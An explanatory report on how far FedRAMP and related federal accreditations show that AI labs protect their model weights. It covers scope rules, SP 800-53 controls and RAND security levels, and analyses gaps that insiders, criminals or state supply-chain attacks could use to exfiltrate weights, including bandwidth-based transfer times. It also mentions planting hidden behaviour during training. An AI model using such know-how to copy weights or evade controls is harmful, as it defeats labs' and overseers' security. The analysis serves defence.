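# US Government Security Accreditation as Evidence That AI Labs Protect Their Model Weights

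## Federal security accreditation and what protecting model weights requires

Security accreditation is how the US government decides whether a computer system is safe enough to hold government information. An assessor checks the system against published security requirements, and an official then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For cloud services, the main route is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). AI developers that want government customers now also use FedRAMP, either directly or through a larger cloud provider, and they advertise the result.

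On May 12, 2026, for example, Second Front (2026), a company that hosts other firms' software for government use, announced that the AI developer Cohere had achieved "FedRAMP High" on its platform, Game Warden. High is the most demanding of FedRAMP's traditional levels. Cohere reached the listing in under 90 days because it inherited controls, meaning it could count a requirement as met wherever the underlying platform already met it. The listing gives a federal buyer useful information, but it is much less clear what it shows about whether a criminal gang, a disgruntled employee or a foreign intelligence service could copy Cohere's trained models.

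### What the weights are and where the copies sit

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that the model uses to turn a question into an answer. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organization RAND that remains the usual starting point on the subject, singles out weights because they are the product of all the computing power, training data and research that went into the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids that expense and, by RAND's estimate, can run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together, but might be able to infer it from the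 weights.

Money is only one reason to steal model weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, pointed out that a thief can remove the safety training that a developer added before release. The developer also cannot control who uses the stolen model or for what, because it cannot monitor queries or close accounts.

There is good evidence that rivals want the capabilities contained in model weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies accused six China-based firms of large campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which doesn't involve taking the weights, so the warning is evidence of a motive for theft but not of theft itself. RAND also counted at least one case, arguably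 two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

A frontier model's weights can fill terabytes, which makes them harder to smuggle out than a design document. But a developer usually has more than one copy to protect. RAND considers five environments in which an organization has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and installations that a separate organization runs. The breakdown below adds storage and treats the clouds that matter for federal sales separately.

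| Where a copy sits | What it is for | Who usually runs the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Learning; the weights are still changing | The developer or a cloud company |
| Storage | Finished models and saved stages of training | The developer or a cloud company |
| Research machines | Fine-tuning, testing, interpretability work | The developer |
| Commercial inference servers | Answering customers and the developer's own staff | The developer, often on rented hardware |
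| Partner clouds | Answering the cloud company's customers | The cloud company |
| Government regions | Answering agencies and their contractors | The cloud company |
| Customer premises | Answering one customer | The customer |

Anthropic has been making more of its models available on government platforms. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, runs separate regions called GovCloud for agencies and for firms with similar compliance needs. In a June newsletter, AWS (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 as newly available there. Anthropic also has its own government platform and had added a newer model to it by September, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026). A model's weights have to be in the region where it answers requests, so each such launch probably means more copies to guard.

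A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so strong security in a government region doesn't protect them if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among its 38 ways of getting at weights and warns that such a copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. Many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability, give the user full access to the weights. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected labs to move them back into data centers.

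### How a federal accreditation proceeds

Federal security accreditation starts with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which makes the head of each agency responsible for the security of the agency's information and the systems that handle it, including systems that contractors run. The law affects vendors mostly through their government customers' requirements. OMB, the White House budget office, requires agencies to use FedRAMP for cloud services, but agencies have not always complied. In *Cloud Security* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, GAO, nine of 24 large agencies reported using cloud services that lacked a FedRAMP authorization.

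The agency next rates the system by impact. Under a federal standard, FIPS 199, it considers how much harm its work, its assets, or individuals would suffer if outsiders read the information, if somebody altered it, or if it became unavailable. Limited harm makes a system Low, serious harm makes it Moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm makes it High. Because the rating depends on the government's information and not the vendor's property, a chatbot that drafts routine public notices may rate as Low or Moderate even if the weights behind it are the most valuable thing its developer owns.

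The impact level then determines the baseline, a selection from NIST SP 800-53, the government's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Google Cloud, in its compliance guide for customers, counts 325 controls in the FedRAMP Moderate baseline and 421 in the High baseline. The High baseline includes every Moderate control, and the totals change as NIST revises the catalogue.

Once the baseline is set, the provider writes a system security plan. The plan defines the system's boundary, describes how the system is built, and explains how the provider meets each control. The boundary deserves as much attention as the controls because the assessor tests what lies inside it. FedRAMP's 2026 rules call it the assessment scope and set out how to define it. Providers that build on another company's platform share responsibility for the controls with the platform's owner. For example, Google gives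 its customers a responsibility matrix that describes what they still have to do. Under the budget office's policy memorandum, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), reviewers should presume that an existing assessment is adequate when another service incorporates it. That presumption is much of the reason a company in Cohere's position can move so fast.

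An independent assessor then tests whether the plan is accurate. FedRAMP recognizes these firms, but the cloud provider hires and pays them, which *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) called a conflict of interest. Providers also told GAO that the assessors were inconsistent. Young's memorandum says only that assessments "may" include "red team" exercises, in which experts attack the system as an adversary would.

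Two decisions follow, which announcements tend to conflate. FedRAMP decides whether the security package is adequate for agencies to use, and since June 2026 it has called a positive finding a certification. An official at each agency separately decides whether to accept the risk of running the service, and signs an authorization to operate (ATO) if so. The agency must presume that the package is adequate for systems at or below the certified impact level unless it shows a "demonstrable need" for more security or finds the package substantially deficient. Young says explicitly that FedRAMP's approval is not an endorsement of the product.

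Many providers need an agency to back them before they get this far. Wilkinson, a FedScoop reporter, describes the Agriculture Department backing the maker of the Grok chatbot, which is seeking FedRAMP High. FedRAMP's public Marketplace shows the stage each offering has reached, its number of agency authorization letters, and its certification class from A to D, which reflects documentation and reporting duties. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) describes Class C as "most akin" to the old Moderate level. Class D succeeds High. A listing can show a high class before any agency has authorized the offering. In April 2026, for example, one was labeled "Class D (High)" while its agency authorization was still in process and it had no authorization letters.

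After approval, the provider must keep scanning for weaknesses, reporting to its government customers and submitting to reassessment. The presumption of adequacy lasts only as long as the provider does so. Google Cloud describes FedRAMP as a continuing program and "not a one-time certification."

All of these steps concern a service. Google Cloud states that individual large language models do not receive their own FedRAMP authorization or Marketplace entry; the authorizations cover the cloud services through which customers reach the models. In *OpenAI GPT, OpenAI GPT OSS, and NVIDIA Nemotron models on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), AWS reported the same approval, FedRAMP High and a defense equivalent, for three families of models on Bedrock, its service for running AI models. OpenAI keeps the weights of its main GPT models secret, but it published the GPT OSS weights for anyone to download, as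 Nvidia did with Nemotron. Since the same approval covers models with secret weights and models with public ones, it cannot depend on the weights being secret.

Many of the measures that protect an agency's data on a server also protect the model weights on that server, so it would be wrong to conclude that Amazon guards GPT carelessly. AWS also advertises "zero operator access" for the engine that runs these models, which should make it harder for an Amazon employee to steal the weights. But that feature is specific to one product, and a reader has to learn about it from the product's description because a "High" accreditation doesn't establish it.

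### FedRAMP, the Impact Levels and CMMC

Two defense programs sit beside FedRAMP, and vendors often list all of them together.

- FedRAMP binds civilian and other federal agencies, and through them the cloud providers that sell to them; it protects unclassified federal information in the cloud.
- The Defense Department's Impact Levels bind cloud providers that serve the department and rank services by the sensitivity of the data: levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, which is not classified but which law or policy requires the holder to protect, and level 6 covers information up to Secret.
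- The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, CMMC, binds defense contractors and looks at the contractors' own networks, where they keep controlled unclassified information, mainly against a NIST standard called SP 800-171.

All three programs base their scope on the government's data. CMMC comes closest to covering a developer's offices and internal machines, but it may leave out any that never handle government information.

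The same developer's name can appear beside different authorization levels. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate level for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API Platform, the service through which other companies' software calls its models. Two months later, AWS announced OpenAI's GPT models at the High level. Both announcements are accurate, but they describe different machines under different operators, so neither level is a sensible summary of OpenAI's security.

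### The attackers, and a scale for defenses

Whether defenses are good enough depends on who is attacking. A criminal group may want something to sell or hold for ransom. An insider, such as a researcher with a grievance or a debt, starts with access that an outsider would spend months trying to obtain. A state intelligence service can develop attacks that use undisclosed software flaws, bribe staff, tamper with equipment before delivery and wait for years.

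RAND turned this range into five security levels, which now serve as a common vocabulary. Security level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, and SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints definitions of the attackers at each level. The SL2 attacker is roughly one skilled person with several weeks and up to $10,000. The SL3 attacker is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider with far fewer resources but real access.

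RAND's benchmarks for SL3 and SL4 include federal standards among other measures. SL3 includes the measures in SP 800-171 or their equivalent. SL4 includes controls comparable to FedRAMP High, though RAND says the organization need not hold the certification itself. Those controls are one of about forty measures that SL4 adds to the requirements of the lower levels. Others include hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored, four independent layers of defense, and a team that regularly tries to smuggle information out. A developer that applied the High controls to every copy of its weights would therefore still need to implement most of the SL4 measures, and a FedRAMP High certification does not establish that the developer has applied the controls to every copy.

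The scale is more useful for specifying which attacker one has in mind than for measuring security. RAND built it from the literature and interviews with about thirty experts, and says the benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the levels above SL3. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since offered a first set of requirements for that level.

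No public register records each developer's security level. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few attempting parts of SL4 and some well behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate, because labs do not state their levels publicly. Federal accreditations are appealing as evidence largely because they help fill this gap. They are public, involve outsiders, and specify a level.

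### Four questions for each accreditation

How much an accreditation reveals about weights depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Which systems did the assessor examine, and which copies of the weights were on them?
2. Which asset do the requirements protect, and against what kind of attacker?
3. Who did the checking, who paid for it, and did anyone test the defenses or only read about them?
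4. After the first approval, who keeps looking, and what happens when something goes wrong?

Cohere's approval covers its models as they run on Game Warden. In the announcement, Second Front makes no claim about the machines on which Cohere trains, stores or studies those models. FedRAMP is meant to protect the information that agencies put into the service. Second Front explains that Cohere inherited controls from an existing authorization, but it does not name an assessor, say what anyone tested in Cohere's own software, or describe future monitoring. Readers can conclude only that at least one copy of the weights probably sits on a platform that passed a demanding review of how it protects agencies' data.

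## The 2026 FedRAMP rules: what a certification asserts and which systems it covers

On June 24, 2026, six weeks after the Cohere announcement, FedRAMP published the Consolidated Rules for 2026, a single rulebook to replace most of its earlier guidance. Providers can earn two types of certification under it: the older Rev5, which relies mainly on documented plans, and the newer 20x, which relies mainly on measured results that FedRAMP groups under Key Security Indicators. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the rules become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, and applications for new Rev5 certifications end on June 11, 2027.

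Two parts of the rulebook are relevant to model weights: what FedRAMP asserts when it certifies a service, and how a provider decides which of its systems an assessor will examine.

### What a certification asserts

FedRAMP claims less for its certifications than the word "certification" suggests. In a May 2026 preview of the rules, it stressed that it does not grant ATOs or accept risk on the government's behalf, and it called the certification classes "unrelated to the overall security" of a service.

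The final text is a little softer. FedRAMP writes in its guidance for agencies that the classes indicate assurance, which here means the amount, frequency, and quality of the information a provider supplies about its security. It adds that they are "not aligned to how secure a cloud service offering is." But FedRAMP also lets agencies use the class to "quickly gauge" how much a provider has invested in security, which would make little sense if class and investment were unrelated.

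| Class | Traditional level | Adequate, in FedRAMP's view, for |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Pilots, testing and uses with very low risk |
| B | Low | Most Low systems, and some Moderate or High ones with extra safeguards |
| C | Moderate | Most Low and Moderate systems, and some High ones with extra safeguards |
| D | High | Most unclassified systems at any impact level |

A higher class brings security requirements. For Class D under Rev5, FedRAMP (2026) requires the provider to apply its security practices to the service and to document a long list of SP 800-53 controls. The provider also needs an independent assessment from the previous three months and a signed ATO from a sponsoring agency.

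The final wording is easier to defend. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* points out that providers can tailor the controls within a baseline, so two providers in the same class may have focused on different controls. A low class is also weak evidence of poor security. FedRAMP notes that many services with "world-class security programs" will pay only for Class A or B, to keep government prices in line with commercial ones. A lab with a Class B certification could therefore protect its weights better than a rival with Class D.

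Class A needs particular care because a provider that holds it can also call itself FedRAMP certified. Under 20x, Class A starts from a SOC 2 Type II report, which comes from a common type of commercial audit. When commenters questioned the reliability of these audits, FedRAMP (2026) replied in a March notice that it knew of the concerns and intended Class A as a temporary step. Providers get two years to schedule an assessment for a higher class.

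Under FedRAMP's guidance, the classes do not indicate a cloud service's level of security, but even specialists can miss this difference between assurance and security. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a July summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the classes as "the level of security to be provided by the cloud service."

### Two views of FedRAMP's job

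FedRAMP narrowed its language because people had read too much into the old term, "authorization." In a January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP reported that providers frequently mistook authorization for a government-wide ATO. Federal employees often thought they could use any authorized service without their agency's oversight. Some agency security officials adopted services believing that FedRAMP or another agency was overseeing security for them, sometimes without reviewing the security package at all. The narrower language makes it harder for an agency to skip its own review.

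FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* describes the program as a point of connection between agencies and commercial services, "not an oversight or enforcement body." OMB, inspectors general and GAO audit the agencies. FedRAMP can, however, withdraw a certification. In July 2026 it placed ten of 662 offerings in remediation, pending revocation, because their providers had failed to answer a test message. That is a serious penalty, but the test only showed whether anybody was reading the provider's security inbox.

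The White House had asked for more in its 2024 policy memorandum, M-24-15, which called for an expert program that could "analyze and validate the security claims" of cloud providers. FedRAMP was to conduct rigorous reviews, make providers quickly fix weaknesses in their architecture, and verify that controls "are reasonable and operate as intended." The memorandum also gave FedRAMP's director the job of deciding how much risk is acceptable in a service that FedRAMP approves.

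The case for this larger role starts from the presumption of adequacy. If agencies must presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate, an expert should examine it first. Young noted that agencies have finite resources for cybersecurity, and one central review would save each of them from repeating the work.

But the memorandum also called for enormous growth. FedRAMP had approved just over 300 offerings by then, and Young wanted a marketplace that could offer agencies "many thousands" of services. One office probably could not examine that many architectures in depth, and FedRAMP seems to have chosen to cover more services instead. When FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* sets out the memorandum's goals for providers, it quotes the goal about technical expertise but stops just before the sentence on rigorous reviews. It shortens the other goals too, so the omission may mean little, but it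 is consistent with how FedRAMP now describes itself.

FedRAMP now expects every rule to go through verification and validation at each independent assessment. But the provider and the assessor it pays do most of that work, and FedRAMP's own part may be smallest for Class D, the highest class. Class D is open only to providers with an agency sponsor, and in the preview FedRAMP described its role on that path as a "completeness check" before certification. In the January proposal, it described Rev5 assessments as "based primarily on a review of filed paperwork."

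This disagreement affects how far to trust FedRAMP's finding, but it doesn't make the finding about model weights. Even if experts at FedRAMP had probed every provider's architecture, they would have been looking for threats to the agencies' data.

### How the scope rule works

The first rule in FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026), labelled MAS-CSO-IIR, determines which systems belong in the assessment. A provider must include every information resource that is likely to handle federal customer data or to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability (whether outsiders can read it, alter it or make it unavailable).

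Much depends on the terms, which FedRAMP (2026) defines separately:

- **Federal customer data** is whatever an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service. It excludes account information and the usage records that the provider generates.
- **Handle** covers any action taken with information, including storing, transmitting, displaying and deleting it.
- **Information resource** covers hardware, software and code, and also employees, policies and procedures.
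- **Likely** means "a reasonable degree of probability based on context."

The provider uses these definitions to decide which of its own systems to include. It must document how information flows through the included systems, and the assessor should check that it has followed the rule. But the rules set no threshold for "likely", so two careful providers with identical systems could include different parts of them.

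FedRAMP deliberately keeps the scope narrow so that providers avoid "unnecessary review of components that do not affect the offering's security," since each extra system adds cost and delay. A lab could use a supplement to show agencies how it guards its training cluster, but it would have to mark the supplement as separate, and the certification would not cover it.

The rules are less strict for outside services. If a provider relies on a resource that is at least partly outside its own scope and is likely to handle or affect agency data, the provider must explain why it uses the resource and how it limits the risk.

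FedRAMP does not cover software that a provider delivers for installation on an agency's own systems, unless the provider and the agency share responsibility for operating it. If a lab delivers a model for an agency to install on its own systems and operate alone, no FedRAMP certification applies to that copy of the weights.

Current certificate holders must follow the rule from January 1, 2027, but they have a grace period until their first independent assessment that begins after that date. Some AI services may therefore keep a boundary set under the older rules for part of 2027.

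### One lab's systems under the rule

Suppose a lab sells a chat service to federal agencies. Agency employees type questions and upload documents, which the model can edit on request. The lab trained the model before it had any government customers and doesn't train on what agencies send. It keeps the government service on separate servers but uses many of the same internal systems for all its work. The results below come from applying the rule's two tests to each system.

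| System | Does it handle agency data? | Is a problem there likely to affect agency data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government chat service | Yes | Yes | In |
| Inference servers, with weights in memory | Yes, every prompt | Yes | In |
| Storage from which those servers load weights | No | Yes, if someone replaces the files | Probably in |
| Deployment pipeline | No | Yes, it can change the live service | In, but doubtful how far back |
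| Identity system | Not normally | Yes, a stolen administrator login opens the service | In where it controls access to the service |
| Training cluster | No | Only through a model that someone corrupted before release | Doubtful, probably out |
| Research laptops | No | Only if they can reach the live service | Out, with exceptions |
| Unreleased models | No | Only if the lab uses them to run the service | Out, with exceptions |

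The certification clearly covers the chat service and the inference servers because agency data passes through both. The storage behind the servers is a less clear case because it contains no agency data, so it is covered only if it meets the second test. An attacker who replaced the stored model with a tampered one might make it leak users' documents or introduce errors when editing them. Most assessors would probably call that a likely effect on confidentiality or integrity. It is harder to argue that the certification covers a backup of the same weights in a different account, since the government servers never load it.

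The deployment pipeline is the set of tools that moves new code and new models onto the live servers. Anyone who controls it can change what the service does with agency data, so it belongs in scope. A finished model may pass from the training cluster to a testing system, then to a release store, and then to the government servers. The lab has to decide how far back along that path a problem is still "likely" to affect an agency, and a reasonable lab might start the scope at the release store.

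Assessing the identity system, which checks who is logging in, could have benefits beyond the government service. If the lab uses one login system for everything, the assessor will examine some of the systems that control access to the research cluster. The lab could instead build a separate login system for the government service, which would be good for agencies. But the company-wide system would then probably be out of scope, and the assessment would reveal less about how the lab guards its other copies of the weights.

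Whether the certification covers the training cluster depends on how one reads "likely." An attacker who tampered with training could plant hidden behavior that survives into the released model and later exposes agency documents. But this attack is indirect, and the lab could argue that its testing before release makes it improbable. If the lab fine-tunes a model on agency data, the cluster is covered because it handles that data itself.

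Most research laptops are out of scope, even if some hold complete copies of the weights. A laptop is in scope if its owner can log in to the live service from it or uses it to investigate problems in agency conversations. Unreleased models are out of scope for a similar reason, since no agency uses them. A lab would have a much weaker case for excluding an unreleased model if it let that model write code for the government service or administer its servers. Unreleased models may well be the lab's most valuable weights, but neither test depends on their value.

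### When the weights are in scope

Even where weights fall inside the scope, the rule isn't designed to keep them secret. An intruder who reaches the storage behind the government servers and replaces the weights with a corrupted version could harm every agency that uses the service. If the intruder only copies the weights, the result could be a disaster for the lab, but the agencies' documents remain private, accurate and available. The rule therefore gives the lab reason to protect the integrity and availability of its weights, because a failure of either can spread to agency data, but little reason to protect their confidentiality.

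FedRAMP defines a reportable incident as one that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. A theft of weights that clearly did not affect that data would not be reportable, although an intruder on an inference server would usually be close enough to agency data to trigger a report. The severity rating of a technical weakness also depends on its estimated effect on agencies, so a flaw that exposed only the weights would presumably rank low.

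This could matter most for access by the lab's own staff. To protect agencies, a lab must limit who can change the stored model, but preventing theft of the weights also requires limiting who can read them. A lab might let only its release system write to the storage while letting hundreds of researchers download from it. General access controls still apply to any system in scope, and a strict assessor might object to so many readers. But an assessor focused on agency data has no strong reason to treat read access as an urgent problem.

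A counterargument is that keeping the weights secret helps protect agency data, because someone with a copy can search offline, for as long as they like, for inputs that make the model leak or alter documents, and then use those inputs against the government service. The definition of "likely" allows this reading. But the same reasoning would apply to the copies on laptops and in the training cluster, which would bring much of the lab into the assessment. The choice is the provider's, and few are likely to choose such a broad assessment.

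How a lab builds its service also affects how many copies of the weights a certification covers. In the preview, FedRAMP wrote that Rev5 typically requires a government-specific version of a product, while 20x is meant to let providers use their existing commercial service. Young also favored shared infrastructure. If agencies and commercial customers use the same inference servers, those servers handle federal customer data, so they and the weights on them belong in scope. A Class C certification of a shared service could therefore cover more copies of the weights than a Class D certification of a small government installation.

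The public will rarely be able to tell which of these arrangements a lab has, because the provider records the scope in a certification package that it keeps in a secure repository. FedRAMP and the service's agency customers have access, and the provider can decide whether to give prospective customers access too.

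## The SP 800-53 High baseline tested against the theft of model weights

The scope rule can leave most copies of a lab's weights outside a FedRAMP assessment. A lab could still apply the High baseline to every system that holds the weights, including the training cluster, research machines and backups. This would make theft considerably harder and would probably defeat many criminal groups. How well it would work against a trusted employee or a foreign intelligence service depends mostly on decisions that NIST leaves to the lab.

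### How a control works

SP 800-53 groups its controls into families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control and SC for system and communications protection. Each control begins with a statement of what the organization must do, and many have enhancements, numbered in parentheses, that add to it. For example, SC-7 requires an organization to monitor and control communications at the edges of its system and at key points inside. Its enhancement SC-7(5) requires the organization to block network traffic unless someone has specifically allowed it.

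Many of the statements contain blanks for the organization to fill in. One example is SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", where exfiltration means moving information out of a system without permission. FedRAMP's *System and Communications Protection (SC)* requires the organization to prevent exfiltration and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency it chooses. Testing every week or every three years could satisfy that wording.

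FedRAMP used to fill in most of these blanks. In June 2026, it announced in *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* that it was removing the vast majority of its values. FedRAMP argued that providers had come to treat its minimums as targets, so if it required something every 30 days, they aimed for 30 days even when their commercial service did it daily. Providers must now record what they actually do, and FedRAMP and the agencies can review it. This may well make the records more accurate, but readers can now infer less about any particular setting from "FedRAMP High", and those without access to the certification package cannot look the setting up.

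A companion guide, SP 800-53A, explains how to assess a control. It breaks the control into small statements that the assessor marks as satisfied or not, and it offers three methods:

- **Examine** means reading documents, settings and logs.
- **Interview** means questioning the people responsible.
- **Test** means operating a safeguard and comparing the result with what should have happened.

AC-6 requires an organization to give people only the access their tasks need. To check this, an assessor could read the list of permissions, ask administrators how they decide who gets them, and try to open a restricted file from an ordinary account. Assessors have some freedom to choose which methods they use and how thoroughly they apply them, so two assessments of the same control can differ a lot in depth.

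Whichever methods the assessor uses, they test the lab against values the lab set itself. If a lab has decided that 300 researchers need to read the weights, the assessor will mainly check that nobody else can, although a strict assessor might question the number.

NIST's Moderate baseline contains 287 controls and enhancements, and its High baseline contains 370, according to myctrl.tools' *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5*, a third-party index of the catalogue. FedRAMP adds its own, which brought its Moderate baseline to 323 and its High baseline to 410 when it adopted the current revision in 2023. Google Cloud's figures of 325 and 421 appear to date from the previous revision.

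FedRAMP requires SC-7(10), the control that most directly addresses exfiltration, for Class D, its successor to High. NIST's own High baseline omits it, according to grokify's *SC*, another third-party list. A lab that adopted NIST's High baseline without going through FedRAMP could therefore leave the control out. The three attempts below assume the stricter FedRAMP version.

### A stolen engineer's credential

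The baseline deals well with a common way to break into a company, in which a criminal group tricks an engineer into typing a password into a fake login page. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* requires phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication for both ordinary and administrator accounts. In practice this usually means a hardware key or similar device that responds only to the genuine site, so the attackers can't log in with the password alone.

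A more capable group would put malware on the engineer's laptop and take over a session after the engineer had logged in. The lab's systems would then treat the group's actions as the engineer's.

The thief's reach would then depend on AC-6. FedRAMP still fills in a few of this control's blanks. For example, people with access to security functions must use an ordinary account for their other work. A thief who steals the ordinary account can't use it to switch off the logs or change the firewall. But the rule doesn't protect files that an engineer reads as part of the job, and those may well include the weights if the engineer debugs the inference servers.

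Encryption gives only limited protection against the theft of weights. SC-28 requires an organization to protect stored information, and an enhancement requires encryption. This would make the data on a stolen disk unreadable, but someone who stole an authorized engineer's session would still get readable weights, because the storage system decrypts files for authorized users. SC-28 also lets the organization specify which information it is protecting, so a lab thinking only of its government customers could list their records and omit the weights.

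The thief would still have to get the file out. AC-4 requires the lab to enforce its own rules about where information may flow. If the lab also blocks traffic by default, a simple upload to an unknown server should fail. However, engineers often need to reach large storage services and code repositories, where a thief can also open an account. AC-4(4), which applies only at High, requires the lab to stop encrypted traffic from bypassing its flow rules, for example by having a device decrypt and inspect it. Inspection could catch the weights if the lab had configured the device to recognize them.

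Several controls give the lab a chance to notice a theft. SI-4 requires it to monitor the system for attacks and unauthorized connections. AU-6 requires it to review logs for unusual activity, and AC-2(12), which NIST reserves for High, requires it to monitor accounts for atypical use. An engineer who usually reads a few gigabytes a day and suddenly reads a terabyte should stand out. But the lab decides what counts as unusual and how often to check, so its choices affect whether anyone would notice in time.

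### How fast a terabyte can leave

The size of the weights gives the defender some time. Sending a 1-terabyte file over a connection that carries 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. A thief might be able to shorten this by compressing the model first. If the lab stores each weight as a 16-bit number, rounding it to 4 bits shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality.

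| Outbound speed | 1 terabyte | 250 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 2.3 days |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 minutes |

With an automatic alarm on large transfers, a lab could interrupt a 22-hour theft in its first few minutes. If its staff only reviewed the logs once a week, which used to be FedRAMP's minimum for AU-6, the lab would probably discover the theft after it was over. At data-center speeds, even a good alarm might come too late unless it cut the connection automatically.

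A limit on outbound volume would help in all of these cases, but no control in the High baseline requires one. SC-7(10) comes closest. In its guidance for that control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*, NIST suggests looking for departures from the expected volume and type of traffic. This is one of several techniques, and it detects large transfers without capping them. The catalogue also has SC-5(2), an enhancement for managing bandwidth, and SC-6, a control that can set quotas. But SC-5(2) is meant for floods of traffic that knock a service offline, SC-6 is meant to keep resources available, and FedRAMP requires neither in any class.

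A limit on outbound data could be practical on the servers that answer customers, because text takes up little space. Suppose a service streams answers to 10,000 people at once, at 50 tokens per second each and about 4 bytes per token. It would send 16 megabits per second, before formatting and encryption add to it. At that rate, a thief would need nearly six days to copy out a terabyte, even using all of the capacity. Customers would then get no answers, and somebody would surely notice. A limit would be harder to set on research machines, because researchers have good reasons to move large files.

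The lab could use such a limit to meet SC-7(10), and an assessor could test it. But another lab could meet the same control with a list of approved destinations and an occasional exfiltration test, and outsiders could not tell the two certifications apart.

### An insider with legitimate access

The thief could also be a researcher who has a grievance or a debt and whose job includes reading the weights. Login controls would not prevent this theft, because the researcher would log in under their own identity.

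PS-3 requires an organization to screen people before giving them access, and to screen them again under conditions the organization defines. The control doesn't specify what the screening must cover. One lab could run a basic criminal-record check while another investigated finances and foreign contacts, and both would comply. Even a thorough check before hiring can't find a grievance that develops two years later. Another control, AC-2(13), requires the lab to disable the accounts of high-risk individuals, but the lab first has to recognize that someone has become high-risk.

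Restricting access would do more, and AC-6 could be valuable if the lab were willing to change how its researchers work. For example, it could build tools that let them run experiments on a model without being able to copy it. However, AC-6 limits access to what people need for their existing tasks. If a lab's ordinary debugging software needs the full weights, everyone who does debugging arguably needs them too.

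The baseline is better at establishing, after a theft, what happened. AU-10 requires evidence strong enough that a person can't plausibly deny having performed a particular action. FedRAMP still sets a minimum for this control, and that minimum covers sending and receiving data. Good logs should deter a researcher who hopes to keep a career in the field, but they are less of a deterrent to someone who plans to leave the country, and they can't get the weights back.

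Monitoring has a similar gap. NIST's High baseline requires additional monitoring of privileged users (SI-4(20)). NIST uses "privileged" for people who can perform security functions, such as administrators. A researcher who can read the lab's most valuable model but can't change any security settings might not count as privileged.

The insider could also take the weights without using the network. MP-7 requires the lab to restrict or prohibit only the types of removable storage that the lab specifies, so it would stop someone from using a portable drive only if the lab had listed such drives. AC-20 covers outside systems, including personal devices. It allows the lab either to ban the types of system it specifies or to set terms for keeping the lab's information on them. A lab that let researchers work on personal laptops could comply by writing down the terms.

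The most direct protection would be to require a second person's approval before anyone could export the weights. SP 800-53 contains such a measure, an enhancement called dual authorization, but NIST left it out of all three baselines.

### A state service in the supply chain

A state intelligence service could get into the lab's servers by breaking into the company that makes their management software and adding malicious code to a routine update. It would not need to steal a login or recruit anyone at the lab.

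SR, the supply chain family, is the natural place to look for a defense. FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)* lists 27 controls and enhancements, and Class D includes 14 of them. The lab must have a plan and a team for supply chain risks, review its suppliers, arrange for them to report compromises, inspect selected components for tampering, and guard against counterfeits. FedRAMP's guidance also requires a record of who has had custody of devices, including replacements, before they enter the system. Compared with Class C, Class D adds only SR-9, which requires a tamper protection program, and SR-9's one enhancement.

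Most of these measures would be unlikely to stop the poisoned update. The product is genuine, so the counterfeit controls don't apply. CM-14 requires the lab to verify a digital signature before installing components that the lab has specified, but a spy inside the supplier's build system can have the malicious version signed like any other. The lab gets a warning under SR-8 only if the supplier discovers the break-in. SR-6 requires the lab to review its suppliers, but the lab decides how often, and a review might consist of a questionnaire.

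Most of the controls that would require more of suppliers are optional. FedRAMP omits SR-4, which requires an organization to document where its components came from, from every class. It also omits SR-4(3), on checking that a delivered component is genuine and unaltered, and SR-6(1), on testing and analyzing parts of the supply chain. A lab could adopt all three voluntarily, but they would not reliably expose a well-hidden change to a large program.

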